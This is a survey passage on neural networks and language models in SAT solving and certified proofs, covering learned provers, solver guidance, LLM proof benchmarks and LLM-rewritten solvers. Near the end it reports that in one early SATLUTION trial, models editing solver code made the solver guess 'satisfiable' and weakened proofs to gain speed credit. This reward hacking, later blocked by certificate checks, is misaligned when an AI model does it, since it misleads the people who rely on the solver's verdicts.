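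Pigeonhole formulas have refutations of polynomial length if the prover can define suitable new variables, as Haken notes. These refutations remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. For three pigeons and two holes, the new variables are p, defined as "a1, or both a2 and c1", and q, defined as "b1, or both b2 and c1". In effect, whichever of a and b is in hole 2 moves to the hole that pigeon c occupied. Resolution can then derive p, q and "not-p or not-q", the contradiction for two pigeons and one hole. For larger formulas, the prover repeats this reduction, and each round takes polynomially many steps.

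Heule and colleagues point out that DRAT proofs can include such definitions and are as powerful as extended resolution, up to a polynomial factor in length. Existing DRAT checkers could therefore check the proofs of a learned prover that used definitions.

Choosing the definitions is the hard part of extended resolution. A formula with 40 variables has 80 literals, which allow 3,120 different definitions of the form "a and b" before the prover has introduced any new variables. A definition usually helps the proof reach the empty clause only many steps later, so a network would get little immediate feedback on its choice. The network would also need different teacher proofs, since the resolution proofs from BooleForce contain no new variables. Stronger proof systems do not make short proofs easy to find in general, either. Atserias and Müller cite a proof that, if the RSA cryptosystem is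 secure, no efficient search method exists for Extended Frege, a system equivalent in power to extended resolution.

### Proofs that can count

Cutting planes is a proof system that replaces clauses with inequalities between whole numbers, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "a1 or a2" becomes a1 + a2 ≥ 1, and "not-a1 or not-b1" becomes a1 + b1 ≤ 1. A prover can add inequalities, multiply them by positive whole numbers, or divide them, rounding the result. Nordström (2015) connects cutting planes with pseudo-Boolean solvers, in the way that resolution corresponds to CDCL.

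Cutting planes can refute the three-pigeon formula by counting. Adding the three inequalities for hole 1 gives 2(a1 + b1 + c1) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding down gives a1 + b1 + c1 ≤ 1, so the hole contains at most one pigeon. The same is true of hole 2, so the two holes contain at most two pigeons in total. But adding the pigeon clauses gives a total of at least three, which is a contradiction. The argument for any number of pigeons takes polynomially many steps, although other formulas need exponentially long proofs in cutting planes too.

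A learned cutting-planes prover would have to choose numbers as well as lines of the proof, because it could multiply an inequality by any positive whole number. NeuRes, by contrast, picks from a finite grid of clause pairs. The cutting-planes prover's graph would also need to represent coefficients, and its training proofs would have to come from a pseudo-Boolean solver such as RoundingSat, which can already write checkable proofs.

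### Testing a refutation without reading it

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, from November 2026, spares the user from reading the refutation but does not shorten it. The protocol turns each clause into a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. For example, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). If C, D and E are the polynomials of three clauses, then E follows from C and D exactly when C · D · (1 − E) is 0 for every assignment of true or false to the variables.

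When a prover derives x from "x or y" and "x or not-y", the product of the two premises' values and 1 − E should always be 0, where E is the value of the conclusion. If x is 1, then 1 − E is 0. If x is 0, the product is y(1 − y), or y − y². The protocol replaces y² with y, since they are equal when y is 0 or 1, and the result is 0. If the prover had wrongly derived y from the same clauses, the product would be x(1 − y), which isn't always 0.

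To tell these cases apart, the verifier chooses random values from a number system with about 2.3 quintillion elements. With these values, x(1 − y) is almost never 0. Extra variables for the line numbers combine all the steps of a refutation into one polynomial, so a few random tests cover the entire proof. The verifier doesn't have this polynomial, so it asks the provers for values and checks that the answers are consistent. The verifier's running time is linear in the size of the formula and grows only logarithmically with the proof's length.

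The guarantee requires two provers that can't communicate, or one prover that the user trusts to answer some queries independently of earlier ones. A user can't verify either condition from outside, so the protocol protects against errors but not against deliberate attacks. The zero-knowledge protocol that Karthikeyan and colleagues improved is built to withstand a dishonest prover, but it has to process every step of the proof.

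In tests on 2,890 formulas with up to 250 variables, the interactive verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional checker on the larger formulas. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver took to find the refutation. The implementation left out the test of whether the provers' answers come from a polynomial of the right form. From these results, the paper extrapolates that checking a one-terabyte refutation would take about 50 kilobytes of messages, but calls this speculative.

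For a neural prover, the protocol would reduce only the user's work. The network would still have to find the full refutation, and the machine running it would have to store the proof and answer queries about it. The protocol works directly on resolution proofs, so NeuRes's output is in a suitable form. The protocol doesn't yet work on DRAT proofs, which solvers can already use to record the new definitions that make pigeonhole refutations short.

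## Networks that steer a conventional solver

NeuRes is slow because it runs its network for every resolution step or every few steps. Other systems leave all the inferences to a conventional solver and use a network only to influence where it searches. The network may affect which variable the solver decides next (branching), which value it tries first for that variable, or, in provers that search by deriving clauses, which clause they use next. The solver writes the certificate as usual.

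### Why bad advice costs only time

A CDCL solver's proof lists the clauses it learned, not the decisions it made. Each learned clause follows from clauses the solver already had, whatever decisions led to the conflict. In the four-clause formula, the solver started by setting x to false and learned the clause x. If a network has it set y to false instead, clause 1 forces x to be true, clause 3 becomes false, and the solver learns the clause y. The next conflict gives not-y and then the empty clause. This refutation also takes three resolutions, and a checker would accept either one.

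A guided solver is therefore as sound with random advice as with good advice. It also remains complete, as long as it doesn't discard learned clauses too freely. Every conflict adds a clause that the solver didn't have, and n variables allow only 3^n clauses, so the search must end. But bad advice can make the search much longer, and a solver with a time limit may then give no answer.

If a solver learns clauses only by resolution, no choice of variables can give it a short refutation of the pigeonhole formulas. On ordinary problems, good guidance from a network should still shorten proofs by reducing the number of conflicts, since each conflict adds a learned clause to the proof file.

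### One call before the search

The design that needs the least computation runs the network once, before the solver starts. *NeuroBack* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this design to choose the first value that the solver tries for each variable. The network is trained to predict the backbone, which is the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. For example, the clauses "x or not-y", "y or z" and "y" force y to be true, and then x, so both belong to the backbone, while z can take either value. A wrong value for a backbone variable always leads to a conflict eventually.

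Wang and colleagues trained on about 120,000 satisfiable formulas. Half were copies of the others with the backbone variables negated, which made "true" and "false" equally common as labels. The trained network predicts a value for every variable, including those outside the backbone, on the assumption that what it has learned also applies to values that most satisfying assignments share. With these starting values, the solver Kissat needed no graphics processor and solved up to 5.2% more problems from the SAT Competition 2022 and up to 7.4% more from 2023.

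Accurate predictions don't guarantee a faster solver. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier project that predicted 78% of backbone values correctly and still didn't make MiniSat faster. Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, avoid the problem by training directly on the solver's search cost. Their network gives each variable x a positive weight w(x) and a first value. The solver then picks the variable with the highest

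w(x) · score(x)

where score(x) is whatever the solver would normally use. In the CDCL solver Glucose, a variable's score rises whenever it is involved in a conflict, and the weight makes it rise faster or slower. The advice therefore affects the whole run, while the solver can still respond to what it finds.

Training uses reinforcement learning. For each formula, the program samples 40 sets of weights and values, runs the solver with each, and counts its decisions. Sets that needed fewer decisions than the average for that formula become more likely, and the others less likely. Each round covers 100 formulas and training takes 2,000 rounds, for a total of 8 million solver runs. This is practical only because each training formula takes a fraction of a second to solve.

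The tests used larger formulas of the same kinds. These are average times in seconds, including the network call, for Glucose and for March, a solver that examines the consequences of each decision more carefully before making it:

| Formulas | Glucose | Glucose, guided | March | March, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, 400 variables, satisfiable | 598 | 187 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Random 3-SAT, 400 variables, unsatisfiable | 1,896 | 1,113 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
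| Colouring a 600-node graph, unsatisfiable | 194 | 155 | 314 | 197 |
| Breaking a cipher, unsatisfiable | 162 | 65 | 467 | 169 |

The gains from guidance are large, but choosing the right solver can matter more. On the unsatisfiable random formulas, March without guidance was 40 times as fast as Glucose with it. On the cipher, March with guidance only matched unguided Glucose.

Fewer decisions explain only part of the speedup. On the unsatisfiable random formulas, guidance cut Glucose's decisions by 6% and its running time by 41%, so each decision must have led to much less work.

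Tönshoff and Grohe trained a separate network for each solver and each kind of formula, so the results don't show that one network could guide a solver on every kind of formula. However, the weights learned with the two solvers were correlated, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.85, which suggests that the weights reflect properties of the formulas more than the particular solver.

Training on search cost also works where hand-picked targets fail. Graph-colouring formulas have no backbone, because swapping two colours in a solution gives another solution. In the unsatisfiable random formulas, the cores solvers extracted contained nearly every variable, so a network could learn nothing useful from them. Where Tönshoff and Grohe could train on cores or backbones, their method usually sped up Glucose more than training on those targets did. On unsatisfiable random formulas, backbone predictions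 slowed March by about 10%.

### A negative result on industrial formulas

In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) also call the network once, to predict the order in which the solver should first consider the variables. They began by measuring how much the first decision matters. For each of eight satisfiable formulas, they picked 50 variables and ran the solver CaDiCaL 1,000 times starting with each one, with the remaining variables in random order. Starting with the best variable made a large difference on small random formulas. On random formulas with 250 variables, it was only 5.6% faster than starting with the median choice, and on the four competition formulas the gain ranged from 0.8% to 22.5%.

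They then tried three training targets:

- an order that ranks variables by how many conflicts they took part in when a solver solved the formula;
- an order based on how quickly the solver finished when it started with each variable;
- the best order found by repeatedly shuffling variables and keeping any improvement.

Networks trained on random formulas with 20 to 40 variables cut the solver's work by more than half on some larger formulas, but the benefit shrank quickly above 200 variables. On a mixed set of generated formulas, some of which imitate industrial ones, training on the second or third target saved 10% to 20% on easier cases but had no clear benefit on harder ones. Labelling with those two targets requires solving each formula many times, so only the first was practical for the SAT Competition 2024. The trained network made no significant difference to CaDiCaL or MiniSat there.

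Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the solver's own scores soon replace the predicted order. To test this, they had MiniSat add an order back into its scores at every restart, about once per 1,000 conflicts. They used the true conflict-based order instead of a predicted one, so prediction errors could not have affected the result. This slowed the solver on larger formulas. Making the advice last longer is therefore not enough, at least when it overrides what the solver has learned since. The multiplicative weights of Tönshoff and Grohe may do better because they adjust the solver's scores without replacing them, but neither group ran the comparison needed to confirm this.

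It is also unclear what these networks learn. On the mixed set, predictions from networks trained on the third target had a correlation of only 0.006 with the orders they were supposed to reproduce, but they still helped on the easier formulas. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the networks learn the same simple feature of the variables whichever target they are trained on.

Eriksson and colleagues used NeuroBack's network architecture and part of its training data, but their result doesn't contradict NeuroBack's because they predicted the order of the variables instead of their values and used different solvers. Their result shows that success on small or generated formulas is weak evidence of success on industrial ones.

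### Calls during the search

A network that runs again during the search can take account of what the solver has learned. NeuroCore, by Selsam and Bjørner (2019), in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, periodically replaces the solver's variable scores with predictions of which variables appear in an unsatisfiable core. If the core of a training formula contains k variables, the target gives each of them probability 1/k and all other variables zero. The loss is

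Σ (1/k) · log((1/k)/pi)

where pi is the network's probability for variable i and the sum runs over the core. The target is still in use: Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs*, train a more elaborate network on it.

Within the usual 5,000 seconds per problem, NeuroCore helped MiniSat solve 10% more problems from the SAT Competition 2018, Glucose 11% more and z3 6% more. These are large gains for real competition problems. But Tönshoff and Grohe point out that in later experiments by Selsam and Bjørner, a trained network helped barely more than an untrained one with random weights. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from occasionally disturbing the solver's scores, which a program could do with far less computation. NeuroCore also needed a lot of hardware. According to Wang and colleagues,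 the experiments used 20 graphics processors on five machines to support 400 solver runs in parallel.

Graph-Q-SAT (2020) runs its network for each decision it guides. It uses Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which a network estimates the total future reward from each available action. Here the actions are the solver's decisions, and the aim is to finish quickly. ImitSAT (2026) instead learns to imitate decisions recorded in earlier solver runs. Its network takes the formula and the history of the current run as input, both written as sequences.

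### When a call pays for itself

If a solver handles 10,000 conflicts per second, a 10-millisecond network call takes as long as 100 conflicts, so it must save more than 100 to be worthwhile. Tönshoff and Grohe's network took between 20 and 100 milliseconds per call, which raises the threshold to between 200 and 1,000 conflicts.

Calling the network at every decision is much harder to justify. Solvers commonly make over 10,000 decisions per second. Adding 10 milliseconds to each would lengthen it from 0.1 to 10.1 milliseconds, so the network would have to eliminate 99% of the decisions to keep the total solving time the same. In practice, a solver can call the network at only a few decisions.

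A single network call before the search saves time overall only if the formula is hard enough. If the call takes c seconds and its guidance cuts the search time by a fraction s, the total time falls on any formula that would otherwise take more than c/s seconds. For a 0.1-second call and the 20% saving that Glucose had on graph colouring, this threshold is half a second.

Guidance sometimes helps only within a narrow range of formula sizes. Eriksson and colleagues found that on random formulas, running their network on an ordinary processor was worth the time only above roughly 150 variables, and the reduction in search was already fading above 200. A graphics processor would lower the 150-variable threshold but would not change the size at which the reduction fades.

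### Comparing decisions from the same starting point

Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *SAT-ACT*, limit the network to three or five calls per run and try to give it better training data. A recorded run shows what happened after the decision the solver made, but not what would have happened after a different one. To find out, they stop the solver at up to six points per formula and try up to 16 decisions at each point, setting each of eight variables to true and to false. After each decision, the solver continues on its own within a fixed limit.

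One decision counts as better than another if at least one of these tests favours it and none favours the other:

1. Only its run finished within the limit.
2. Both runs finished, and its run needed no more conflicts, propagations, decisions or restarts than the other, and fewer of at least one.
3. Both runs finished, and its run reached the result more directly, for instance without any further decisions.

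If the tests give conflicting results or show no difference, the pair stays unranked. The tests ranked between 71% and 79% of pairs. For each ranked pair, the loss is log(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a is the network's score for the better decision and b is its score for the worse one. Collecting the data took up to 5.76 million solver runs, which 20 parallel processes finished in about seven hours.

Sun and colleagues added several guidance methods to the same solver, CaDiCaL, and tested them on SR formulas and on two kinds of generated formula that imitate industrial structure. The table gives the change in the number of conflicts, with up to five calls for each method that runs during the search, and the total time that the network took per SR formula:

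| Method | SR | Community structure | Popularity structure | Network time, SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCore | −38.4% | −6.1% | −22.3% | 48 ms |
| Graph-Q-SAT | −24.4% | −6.7% | −3.9% | 103 ms |
| ImitSAT | −0.4% | +1.5% | −1.8% | 73 ms |
| Learning from Algorithm Feedback | −27.0% | −23.4% | −20.1% | 15 ms |
| SAT-ACT | −42.5% | −20.9% | −43.7% | 69 ms |

SAT-ACT reduced conflicts the most on two of the three kinds of formula. On the third, Tönshoff and Grohe's method, which calls its network once, did slightly better with about a quarter of the computation. This test puts Graph-Q-SAT at a disadvantage because its design allows a call at any decision. On unsatisfiable SR formulas alone, SAT-ACT reduced conflicts by 37%, so the solver's proofs should be about a third shorter.

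None of this made the solver faster on these formulas. CaDiCaL often solves them within milliseconds, so even the network that needed the least computation took longer to run than the search it was meant to shorten. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the figures show a more efficient search but no saving in time.

The comparison of decisions also explains only part of the gain. When Sun and colleagues trained the network just to copy CaDiCaL's choices, conflicts on SR formulas still fell by 31%. A perfect copy would have changed nothing, so the benefit must have come from the choices on which the network differed from the solver. As with NeuroCore, an untrained network would have been a useful control. On the other two kinds of formula, the copying network reduced conflicts by only 9% and 16%, so the comparisons clearly added something there.

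The benefit also shrank on larger formulas. With 200 or more variables, calling the same networks up to three times cut conflicts by 28% for SR formulas but by less than 4% for the other two kinds.

For the SAT Competition, Sun and colleagues trained a new network on problems from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on the 1,200 from 2023 to 2025. The formulas were so large that each call to the network took 8 to 10 seconds on an ordinary processor. Three calls could take almost half a minute, but the unguided solver averaged about 800 seconds on the 752 formulas that both versions solved. The guided version took 10.15% less time in total on those formulas, including the calls, and the two versions always gave the same verdict.

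The guided version solved 773 formulas and the unguided one 768. It solved 21 that the unguided version didn't and missed 16 that the unguided version solved, a split that could easily be chance. It solved nine more unsatisfiable formulas but four fewer satisfiable ones. The time saving is better evidence of a real effect, because the guided version was faster on 448 of the 752 formulas that both solved.

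### Choosing clauses in first-order logic

Guidance has helped more in first-order logic, where conventional provers' searches are larger and less predictable. The prover Vampire keeps the clauses it has derived in a waiting set. It repeatedly picks one, combines it with all the clauses it has already picked, and adds the results to the waiting set. By default it alternates between picking the oldest waiting clause and the one with the fewest symbols.

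In *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, Suda (2025) replaced this rule with a network. The network gives each derived clause a fixed score that sets its place in a queue, as in the Vampire guide described earlier.

The training data come from successful proofs. At each moment in a run, the scores define a probability for every waiting clause C,

e^(score of C) / Σ e^(score of D)

where the sum runs over all waiting clauses D. Training raises the probability of the waiting clauses that ended up in the proof. The prover then runs again with the improved network, which gives new proofs to learn from. This is close to the expert iteration used for NeuRes, except that Vampire makes all the inferences.

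Suda trained on 15,000 problems from the TPTP library and tested on the remaining 4,477. With about 10 seconds per problem, Vampire guided by the best network solved 20% more of the test problems than Vampire's default strategy. On problems that both solved, the guided version picked 5.5 times fewer clauses on average. This more than made up for the time spent running the network, which used about 11,600 million of the 30,000 million processor instructions allowed per problem.

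In a longer experiment on the whole library, the guided prover solved 49 problems that no prover had been recorded as solving. Vampire still does better when it runs many strategies in turn. Its competition mode solves 68% of the library's problems with seven processor cores and 120 seconds each, while a single guided strategy solves around 55% in much less time.

Completeness is harder to guarantee here than in SAT. A first-order problem can produce infinitely many clauses, so the search must be fair, meaning that the prover eventually processes every clause it doesn't show to be redundant. A queue ordered only by a network's scores isn't fair, because clauses with better scores could keep arriving forever. This hardly matters with a limit of 10 seconds, and a prover that needed the guarantee could get it by also picking the oldest clause at regular intervals.

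### The running time of NeuRes

NeuRes is slow for the same reason. A guided solver can make thousands of inferences between network calls, but the basic version of NeuRes makes one. On SR(40), it took 45 milliseconds per formula, averaged over satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, compared with 4.5 milliseconds for its teacher, BooleForce.

The variant described earlier, which performs three resolutions per call, cuts the average time to 29 milliseconds and halves the length of the proofs. On unsatisfiable formulas, the number of calls fell by 57% but the time by only 38%, so each call must have taken roughly 45% longer, probably because the extra clauses enlarge both the graph and the attention grid.

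Ghanem and colleagues don't expect any neural method to outperform industrial solvers on its own, and they see more promise in hybrids. For example, NeuRes could run briefly and pass the clauses it derives to a conventional solver. The resolution steps that derived those clauses can go at the start of the solver's proof, so the certificate would still be complete.

| | Verdict-only network | Neural prover | Guided solver |
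|---|---|---|---|
| Example | NeuroSAT | NeuRes | CaDiCaL with SAT-ACT |
| Soundness | no guarantee for "unsatisfiable" | guaranteed if the resolution code is correct | guaranteed if the solver is correct |
| Completeness | none | no guarantee, because the network may never pick the pairs it needs | yes for SAT, given enough time and memory; needs fair search in first-order logic |
| Speed | a fixed number of message-passing rounds | about ten times slower than its teacher on SR(40) | slower on easy formulas, often somewhat faster on hard ones |
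| Certificate | at most a satisfying assignment | a satisfying assignment or a resolution proof | a satisfying assignment or a proof in the solver's usual format |
| Training signal | one label per formula | a solver's proofs and assignments, then the network's own shorter proofs | cores, backbones, recorded decisions or search cost |

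## Language models that write proofs and solvers

Researchers trained the networks described so far on logical formulas and little else. General-purpose language models can also help produce checked answers, in three ways. A model can write the proof itself. It can work as an agent, running programs until it has a result that a checker accepts. Or it can rewrite the code of a solver, which then produces certificates without the model's help. The three approaches require very different skills from the model, but as with NeuRes, what an accepted certificate proves doesn't depend on how good the model is.

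### Writing a proof in an unfamiliar language

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests 24 models on ProofGrid, a benchmark of 15 tasks. Most of the tasks use NDL, a small formal language for natural deduction, the style of proof found in logic textbooks. The prompt describes the whole language in a few pages and gives examples. Arkoudas and Batzoglou left out satisfiability problems because a model could hand them to a SAT solver.

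NDL proofs are natural deduction proofs, not resolution proofs. Resolution applies a single rule to clauses to derive the empty clause. NDL has many rules, works on any propositional formula, allows temporary assumptions, and derives a stated goal from premises. To refute the four-clause formula, an NDL proof could assume x, derive y from clause 3 and not-y from clause 4, and conclude not-x from the contradiction. Clauses 1 and 2 then give y and not-y, and this second contradiction completes the proof. Natural deduction proofs can also be far shorter. For the pigeonhole principle, their length can be polynomial, while resolution proofs must be exponentially long.

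The first proof-writing task has 400 problems, and three quarters of them have at most three variables. A truth table of eight rows would be enough to solve any of those, so the difficulty lies in writing a valid proof. Most of the 400 problems don't need a long proof, since models found correct proofs of at most 36 lines for 90% of them.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored each proof with two checkers. The strict one enforces every rule of the language. The lenient one repairs small mistakes. For example, it adds missing semicolons, ignores double negations and treats "A and B" as the same as "B and A". It stops at the first serious mistake and reports it. A mistake is serious if a conclusion doesn't follow from what the proof has established, or if the proof applies a rule to the wrong kind of formula.

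In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct argument in English and then translated it into NDL. In NDL, "p and q and r" means "p and (q and r)", so its left half is p. Gemini treated "p and q" as the left half, and the strict checker rejected the proof at that step.

| Model | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
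| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 21% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

Repairs raised scores by 19 percentage points on average. They helped mid-range models most, because weak models rarely found a workable argument and the best ones made few slips. The lenient score reasonably measures whether a model can find an argument. The strict score is the relevant one for someone who needs a certificate, unless the repair program also writes out the corrected proof for a strict checker to read. Users would then not have to trust the repair program, just as they don't have to trust the program that converts DRAT to LRAT.

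Models have nearly solved this task, but not others in the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 scored 80% on it with the lenient checker but only 22% on a harder proof-writing task, on which o4-mini scored 6%. No model can yet solve the most difficult tasks.

### Steps that a model rejects out of context

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write wrong steps in proofs but reject the same inferences when asked about them on their own. Even top models that scored well on the separate tasks did this.

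The finding suggests that a model could catch some of its errors by checking its proof one step at a time. But the check would still rely on one model's output, and a conventional checker can do the same job without mistakes and with very little computation. Asking models how sure they are doesn't help much either. On a task that involved filling gaps in proofs about equations, many models were badly calibrated, and overconfidence was the most pronounced problem.

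### Agents with ten minutes and one attempt

ProofGrid tests what models can do without tools. MERLIN-BENCH, by Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, tests agents that can write and run code. An agent has ten minutes and a single attempt to convince a checking program, and the time includes reading the instructions and waiting for the final check. The 100 cases fall into three tiers:

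- In 36 cases, the agent sends one certificate, such as an assignment that satisfies all the mandatory clauses of a formula and enough of the optional ones.
- In 40 cases, the agent has to answer unpredictable questions from the checker.
- In 24 cases, the agent has to satisfy an existing tool. Eight cases use Lean, eight use DRAT, and eight use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

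In one case from the middle tier, the agent must show that two graphs differ in structure, not just in how their nodes are named. The checker secretly picks one of the graphs and shuffles its node names, and the agent has to identify which graph it was. If the graphs had the same structure, the agent could only guess, and would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of being right 24 times in a row.

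| Agent | One certificate (36) | Questions (40) | Lean, Dafny, DRAT (24) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

In a separate test with three runs each, Sol averaged 62.0 and Terra 41.3. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since Sol averaged 16 on the last tier in those runs, compared with 14 in the table. The Claude models also ran in different agent software from the others, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the model.

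### DRAT proofs about circuits

Each DRAT case describes a small circuit with an output called "bad" and gives a number of time steps. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some sequence of inputs can make "bad" true within that many steps. All the circuits are safe, so every formula is unsatisfiable, and the agent has to submit a DRAT proof of at most 16 megabytes. Philipp found a defect in the checker, drat-trim, but it involves a formula with an oddly written number, which shouldn't arise here because the benchmark writes the formulas itself.

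An agent that understands the circuit can write some of these proofs easily. One circuit controls a queue. It allows an item to leave only if the queue isn't empty, and "bad" is true if it allows this while the queue is empty. Suppose "bad" is true at step 10. Unit propagation then shows that the queue is both empty and not empty at that step, which is a conflict, so the clause "not bad at step 10" passes the RUP test. The same works for every other step, so a proof needs one such line for each of the 29 to 33 steps the formula covers, and then the empty clause. A short program can print this proof without search.

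Other circuits need an argument that carries over from one step to the next. In one such circuit, six or seven clients pass around a token that gives permission to act, and the proof must show at every step that no two clients hold it at once.

Shu and colleagues ran one experiment on 16 DRAT cases in which agents could write their own code but couldn't use ready-made specialist software such as a SAT solver. Before each case, the agent had five minutes to study a page of advice. Some agents got general advice, and others got lessons that Sol or Terra had drawn from records of the first two tiers. These are averages over three runs:

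| Agent | Advice | DRAT cases solved (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | general | 12.0 |
| Sol | lessons drawn by Sol | 12.7 |
| Terra | general | 4.3 |
| Terra | lessons drawn by Terra | 7.0 |
| Terra | lessons drawn by Sol | 8.7 |

Sol's improvement is smaller than the variation between its runs. Terra's score doubled with Sol's lessons, which is harder to attribute to chance, although none of the lessons came from DRAT tasks. Sol's 12 out of 16 is a respectable result for an agent that had ten minutes to find each proof or write a program that found it. But these circuits are small and regular, so the result is little evidence of how Sol would perform on the industrial formulas in solver competitions.

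### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Shu and colleagues examined why Sol and Terra failed in the 40 cases with questions. They separated failures of method, where the agent never found an adequate approach, from errors of procedure, such as sending a malformed message or losing track of the exchange. One run could have both. Sol failed in 16 cases; it made procedural errors in seven of them and had the right method in eight. Terra failed in 31 cases; it made procedural errors in 18 of them and had the right method in seven.

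They then gave Terra different kinds of help with the same cases:

| Help given to Terra | Cases solved (of 40) |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| How to manage time, messages and files | 14 |
| A general method for that type of problem | 9 |
| The general method, plus how this case was built and a strategy for it | 22 |

The general method changed how runs failed but left the score the same. The number of runs without an adequate approach fell from 24 to 18, but the number that had one and still failed rose from 7 to 13. Similarly, models in ProofGrid found valid arguments more often than they could write valid proofs.

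NeuRes avoids most of this problem because ordinary code carries out every step. A language-model agent could get some of the same benefit from a tool that accepts only valid steps, but it could no longer write a whole proof with one short program.

### Calling a solver and passing on its certificate

If the problem is already a formula in clauses, an agent with access to a SAT solver such as CaDiCaL can simply run the solver to get a certificate and pass the LRAT file to a checker. The model doesn't have to reason about the formula, and the certificate is as good as any other.

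Using a solver is the best method for most formulas, since solvers are faster and more reliable than any language model at this task. Tools also help greatly with problems that have no ready-made formula. On 18 of the MERLIN-BENCH cases that need a single certificate, Sol solved 12 with tools and 2 without, while Terra solved 10 with tools and 2 without.

A model's training may sometimes be more useful than a solver's speed. For example, a model that recognised a large pigeonhole formula and had learned the right definitions could write a program to print a short DRAT refutation.

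When the problem is in English, the agent also has to translate it into clauses, and the certificate can't reveal a mistake in the translation.

### From an LRAT certificate to a Lean theorem

*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) presents lrat-catcher, a tool that uses an LRAT certificate to prove in the proof assistant Lean that a formula is unsatisfiable. Other Lean proofs can build on the resulting theorem, which they can't do with the output of an external checker.

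Lrat-catcher uses an LRAT checker that comes with Lean and has been proved correct. If the checker returns "true" for any certificate, the formula is unsatisfiable, so proving the theorem only requires showing that it returns "true" on this input. The most cautious method is to replay every step of the certificate in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks all Lean proofs. But that produces a proof as large as the certificate, which can exhaust the computer's memory. Lrat-catcher instead runs the checker as compiled code and records the result as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Users then have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

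The Lean tasks in MERLIN-BENCH would reject such a theorem because they reject any proof that depends on an axiom. That rule makes sense for a benchmark, where an agent might otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove. A user of lrat-catcher can use Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem and see exactly what has been assumed.

lrat-catcher can read a certificate in blocks while the solver is still writing it, and discard clauses that the solver has deleted. It needed less than 4 GB of memory for a certificate of about 500 GB. Szeider also solved the empty-hexagon problem again and imported all 174 terabytes of certificates without storing any of them. However, on a 276 MB certificate, lrat-catcher used about 15 times as much processor time as lrat_isa, the fastest verified checker in the comparison.

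Streaming also makes it easier for other people to repeat a result. Nobody kept the certificates from the earlier formal proof of the empty-hexagon theorem. The Pythagorean triples project's page linked to a 68 GB archive from which others could rebuild the proof, but by August 2026 the link no longer worked. Anyone who doubts these results has to run the solver again, and with streaming they don't need hundreds of terabytes of storage to do so.

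A user can verify the translation into clauses by writing the translation program in Lean and proving that if its output is unsatisfiable, the original statement is true. If the translation is wrong, the Lean proof fails. Szeider did this for five problems, including the Ramsey number R(4,4) = 18, the smallest number of people that always includes four who all know each other or four who are all strangers. A language-model agent could write the translation, prove it correct and run the solver, and a reader would only have to judge whether the Lean statement expresses the intended question.

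### Solvers rewritten by language models

Language models can also improve the solver itself. In AutoSAT, by Yiwen Sun and others, models rewrite a CDCL solver's heuristics, the rules that guide its search. The resulting solvers outperformed MiniSat, including versions with tuned parameters, on 12 of 19 sets of test problems, and outperformed Kissat, a much stronger solver, on four.

SATLUTION goes further by letting models change any part of a solver. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave it the code of five solvers from the SAT Competition 2024. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code. The new version then had to pass two rounds of tests:

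1. It had to compile and run on 115 very easy formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer.
2. It had to solve harder formulas with known answers. A program checked every satisfying assignment against the formula, and an external checker verified a DRAT proof for every "unsatisfiable".

Only versions that passed both rounds could earn credit for speed. The system measured speed on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition, which took about an hour on 800 machines, and gave the results to the models for the next cycle.

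Over 70 cycles, four versions failed the checks on answers or proofs, 11 crashed on some problems and nine were much slower than before. No version that passed both rounds gave a wrong verdict on the competition problems.

The team then tested the solvers on the problems from the 2025 competition, which it had not used to develop them. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. The winner and runner-up of that competition solved 334 and 331 on the same machines, slightly more than in the official results.

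An earlier trial shows why the proof checks were needed. The models worked for 20 cycles without the fixed rules that the team later gave them, which included a ban on guessing and a requirement for DRAT proofs. Seven cycles failed, and another eight produced much slower solvers. Some changes made the solver stop early and predict that the formula was satisfiable, and others weakened the proofs. Rewarding a model for a faster solver encourages such shortcuts, because guessing is faster than searching. If every answer needs a certificate, a guess that the solver can't certify gets no reward.

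### AI-written solvers in competition

The 2026 SAT Competition offers separate prizes for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in all four tracks. These solvers can't win the regular prizes, but each track's other rules still apply to them. An AI-generated solver therefore has to prove its "unsatisfiable" answers in the Main track but not in the Parallel track.

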